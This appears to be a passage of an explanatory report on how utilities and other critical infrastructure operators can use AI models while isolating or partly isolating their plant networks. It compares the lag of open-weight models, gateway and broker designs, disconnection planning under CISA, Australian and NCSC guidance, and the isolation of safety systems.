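Open-weight models range from under 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card. A model with 3 trillion takes up 6 terabytes, which fills 75 cards with 80 gigabytes each, and it needs more memory while it runs. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces this to 19 cards, possibly with some loss of accuracy. The operator also needs spare parts and people to maintain the machines.

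Small models improve quickly. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models of at most a year earlier. A utility with a modest budget can therefore have a fairly capable assistant if it accepts performance that lags behind the best current models.

The most capable models are closed, and customers mostly reach them over a network. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones since January by an average of four months, or 8 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. That is similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

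Other measurements give larger gaps for some abilities. In October, Epoch AI put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber skills, and the UK AI Security Institute's earlier estimate was four to seven months (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of roughly four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to the public tests. An operator should therefore rely more on its own tests.

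An isolated operator is further behind than these figures suggest. If it installs a new open-weight model once a year, after a month of testing, its model is about five months behind the best closed model when installed and 17 months behind just before it is replaced. How much this matters depends on the task.

| Task | Importance of the gap |
|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, demand forecasting, maintenance prediction | None, if a small model trained on the operator's own data does the work |
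| Finding procedures, summarising logs, choosing from a fixed list of grid tools | Small, if the local model passes the operator's tests |
| Diagnosing an unfamiliar fault that involves several systems | Probably significant |
| Searching software for flaws, investigating an intrusion | Significant, because attackers may be using newer models |

Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the software company DevRev, told Gillin that open-weight and leading closed models were almost equally accurate on business tasks. He was referring to his own company's benchmark, which tests office work rather than grid operation, so it is weak support for the second row. An isolated operator can also still use a hosted model to search for flaws, since staff can give the model a copy of the software outside the plant. Using a hosted model to investigate an intrusion is harder, because the evidence is inside the boundary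 and there is little time to move it out.

### Partial isolation

Several designs restore part of what full isolation takes away.

| Design | What it makes easier | What outsiders can still do |
|---|---|---|
| One-way gateway pointing outwards, with a person returning the advice | Outside monitoring, use of hosted models | Read the exported data, give false advice |
| Brokered zone between networks | Repairs, remote support, use of hosted models | Misuse an approved connection, attack the broker |
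| Locally installed closed model | Access to a closed model without sending data out | Alter an update, withhold a licence |
| Encrypted processing on rented hardware | Use of large models without buying machines | End the service, attack the hardware |
| Normal connection with rehearsed disconnection | Nearly everything, in normal times | Anything the connection allows until staff cut it |

A one-way gateway sends readings from the plant to a model outside it. An employee reads the model's answer on a separate screen and decides whether to act on it. An attacker who controls the outside model can't send a command or a malicious file into the plant, but can recommend switching operations that would overload a line. The operator should therefore check the advice with grid software inside the boundary. This method suits occasional, short advice. A person who has to copy forty settings an hour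 will stop thinking about them, and somebody will eventually propose a cable to send the settings directly into the plant.

A badly installed gateway can also disrupt operations, the Australian Signals Directorate warns, because many network protocols require a reply to each message and the gateway may drop these replies. The outside model can't request a lost reading again, so the sender should number its messages to make gaps obvious. CISA and its partners suggest sending only the values or summaries the model needs, through a holding area that records each transfer. Sending less data also gives an eavesdropper less to use in forging readings.

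A brokered zone is a small network between the plant and the outside world. A supplier's engineer connects to a computer in the zone, and that computer makes a separate connection to the plant equipment, so the engineer never reaches the equipment directly. NCSC recommends that connections across the plant's boundary start from inside, so that no entrance is left open to outsiders. It also recommends that staff enable these connections only when needed. CISA adds that the computer in the zone should require a second proof of identity and can record each session.

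An attacker who steals an engineer's login can still do whatever that engineer is allowed to do. The broker is also exposed and needs frequent patches, but operators can patch the equipment behind it less often with less risk. A server in the zone can also download updates for security software and pass them on, so staff don't have to carry them in.

An operator that installs a closed model locally still depends on the supplier's licence. The supplier may not offer its best model for local installation, since customers could steal the weights. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a law firm's advice to operators, recommends identifying recovery procedures that depend on licensing servers. An operator should test whether the model still starts after a long disconnection and after a complete reinstallation, because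 some software contacts its supplier only then.

Confidential computing hides an operator's model and data from the company that owns the rented hardware. The processor keeps both encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside the chip. Before sending anything, the operator's software checks a signed statement from the chip about which program is running. In 2025, researchers defeated this protection on several server processors by attaching inexpensive equipment between the processor and its memory. Some recovered secret keys and forged the signed statements.

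Those attacks required physical access to the server, which the hosting company has. An attack published in 2026 needed only control of the server's main software. Manufacturers have repaired some weaknesses but generally don't promise protection against physical tampering. Encryption also doesn't stop the host from switching the service off, and the model's answers still have to enter the plant. Another method, homomorphic encryption, computes on data without decrypting them. It could work for the small detector but is far too slow for a large language model in a control room.

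### A connection that staff can cut

An operator can also stay connected in normal times and prepare to disconnect in a crisis. In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to run vital systems for three months without outside connections. Automated processes that rely on those connections would probably become manual for that time. The Colonial Pipeline attack of 2021 shows why this ability matters. After intruders broke into its office network, the company shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States as a precaution, and fuel shortages on the East Coast lasted a week.

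The later guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 28 July, adds a five-stage plan for a fictional electricity transmission company. The company first blocks remote workers, then staff who reach the plant's systems from the office network. Next it cuts all links between the office and plant networks, then the less important links to other operators, and finally everything else. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage.

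The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the disconnection of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss hidden dependencies. For example, the plant may get its clock signal or check staff logins through the office network. If so, the detector could stop working when staff cut the link, even though its model runs locally. An assistant that uses a hosted model would certainly stop. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to work without it, so the test also has to include working by hand.

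Disconnection doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so the Australian Signals Directorate also wants operators to keep tested offline backups and be able to rebuild vital systems completely. For the detector, the backup should include the weights, the alarm threshold, the scaling code and the runtime. Three months of emergency isolation creates the same backlog of fixes as one delivery interval in the example above. Staff should install the urgent ones before they reconnect.

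### Where the authorities differ

National agencies broadly agree on how to connect AI to a plant. They want data to flow out of the plant, outside access to go through brokers, and conventional or manual control to remain available. They differ more on how far operators should go towards isolation.

| Guidance | Position on isolation |
|---|---|
| CISA and partners on AI, December 2025 | Push data out or use a broker; return to non-AI control when the model performs badly |
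| CISA's zero-trust guide, April 2026 | Assume that intruders are already inside; don't rely on an air gap alone; plan any disconnection with plant engineers |
| Australia, October 2025 | Be able to run vital systems disconnected for three months |
| Australia, CISA and partners, July 2026 | Physical isolation protects best; use separate equipment and be able to disconnect completely |

CISA's April guide warns that cutting connections aggressively can disrupt critical processes and even cause safety incidents, and suggests that limited separation within the network may sometimes be a better first step. Three months later, CISA co-published advice that the final aim must be to run critical services in isolation. The two positions are compatible if the operator has prepared, because the April warning mainly concerns disconnection during an incident. SecurityWeek's *CISA Launches ‘CI Fortify’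 to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for Geopolitical Cyber Conflict* reports that CISA wants operators to prepare for weeks or even months of isolation, without setting a fixed target as Australia does.

Britain's NCSC asks operators to justify each connection in writing and to state whether it would make later isolation harder. According to Industrial News' *NCSC urges CNI to plan cyber response*, the agency has also urged operators to prepare for severe attacks, citing coordinated attacks on Polish energy infrastructure.

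The July guidance makes an exception for operators with scattered sites or services that need the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate advises those that depend on a phone company's lines to treat the lines as hostile and to encrypt traffic with dedicated devices rather than functions built into the plant equipment. It also says they should be able to rebuild vital systems quickly.

### Isolated safety functions or observed ones

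Some engineers would keep every safety function completely isolated. A system that shuts down a reactor or stops a pump has a narrow task and rarely needs new data, so a connection adds little and gives attackers a way in. The Australian Signals Directorate lists one attack on such equipment, the Triton malware of 2017, which targeted systems that protect human life at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

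Others think a system that nobody monitors or patches is the greater danger. Duncan Greatwood, who runs Xage Security, told SecurityWeek that isolation is not enough without control inside the network, because attackers often get in through trusted connections or stolen logins long before a crisis. His company sells products for controlling such access, but CISA similarly says that air gaps create a false sense of security. If staff inspect an isolated controller once a year, malware that arrives on a random day goes unnoticed for six months on average.

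A one-way gateway resolves part of this dispute because it can send logs from the safety system to outside specialists without giving anyone a network path back in. A float switch with no software needs no patches, so the remaining disagreement is about programmable safety systems, which have flaws and are hard to stop for repairs. It seems better to isolate these systems, send their logs out, and patch them during planned shutdowns, provided that staff strictly control laptops and USB drives. AI systems need more frequent changes and more outside data, which is a good reason to keep them out of the safety system.

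For everything else, the answer depends on the site.

| Fact about the site | Favours full isolation | Favours a controlled connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One fenced site with its own cables | Many stations linked by a phone company |
| Visitors and files | Few laptops or drives enter | Technicians and documents arrive every week |
| Rate of change | Equipment and software stay the same for years | New equipment and urgent repairs are common |
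| Staff | People on site can monitor and repair the system | The operator depends on outside specialists |
| Loss of the connection | Staff can run the plant by hand | Losing remote control would itself be dangerous |

Visitors who connect devices to an isolated network may matter more to its security than its cabled connections to other networks. If a technician's laptop connects every week, it is no longer plausible to assume that malware will be delivered only once a century, and the case for waiting 75 days for a repair is no longer plausible either.
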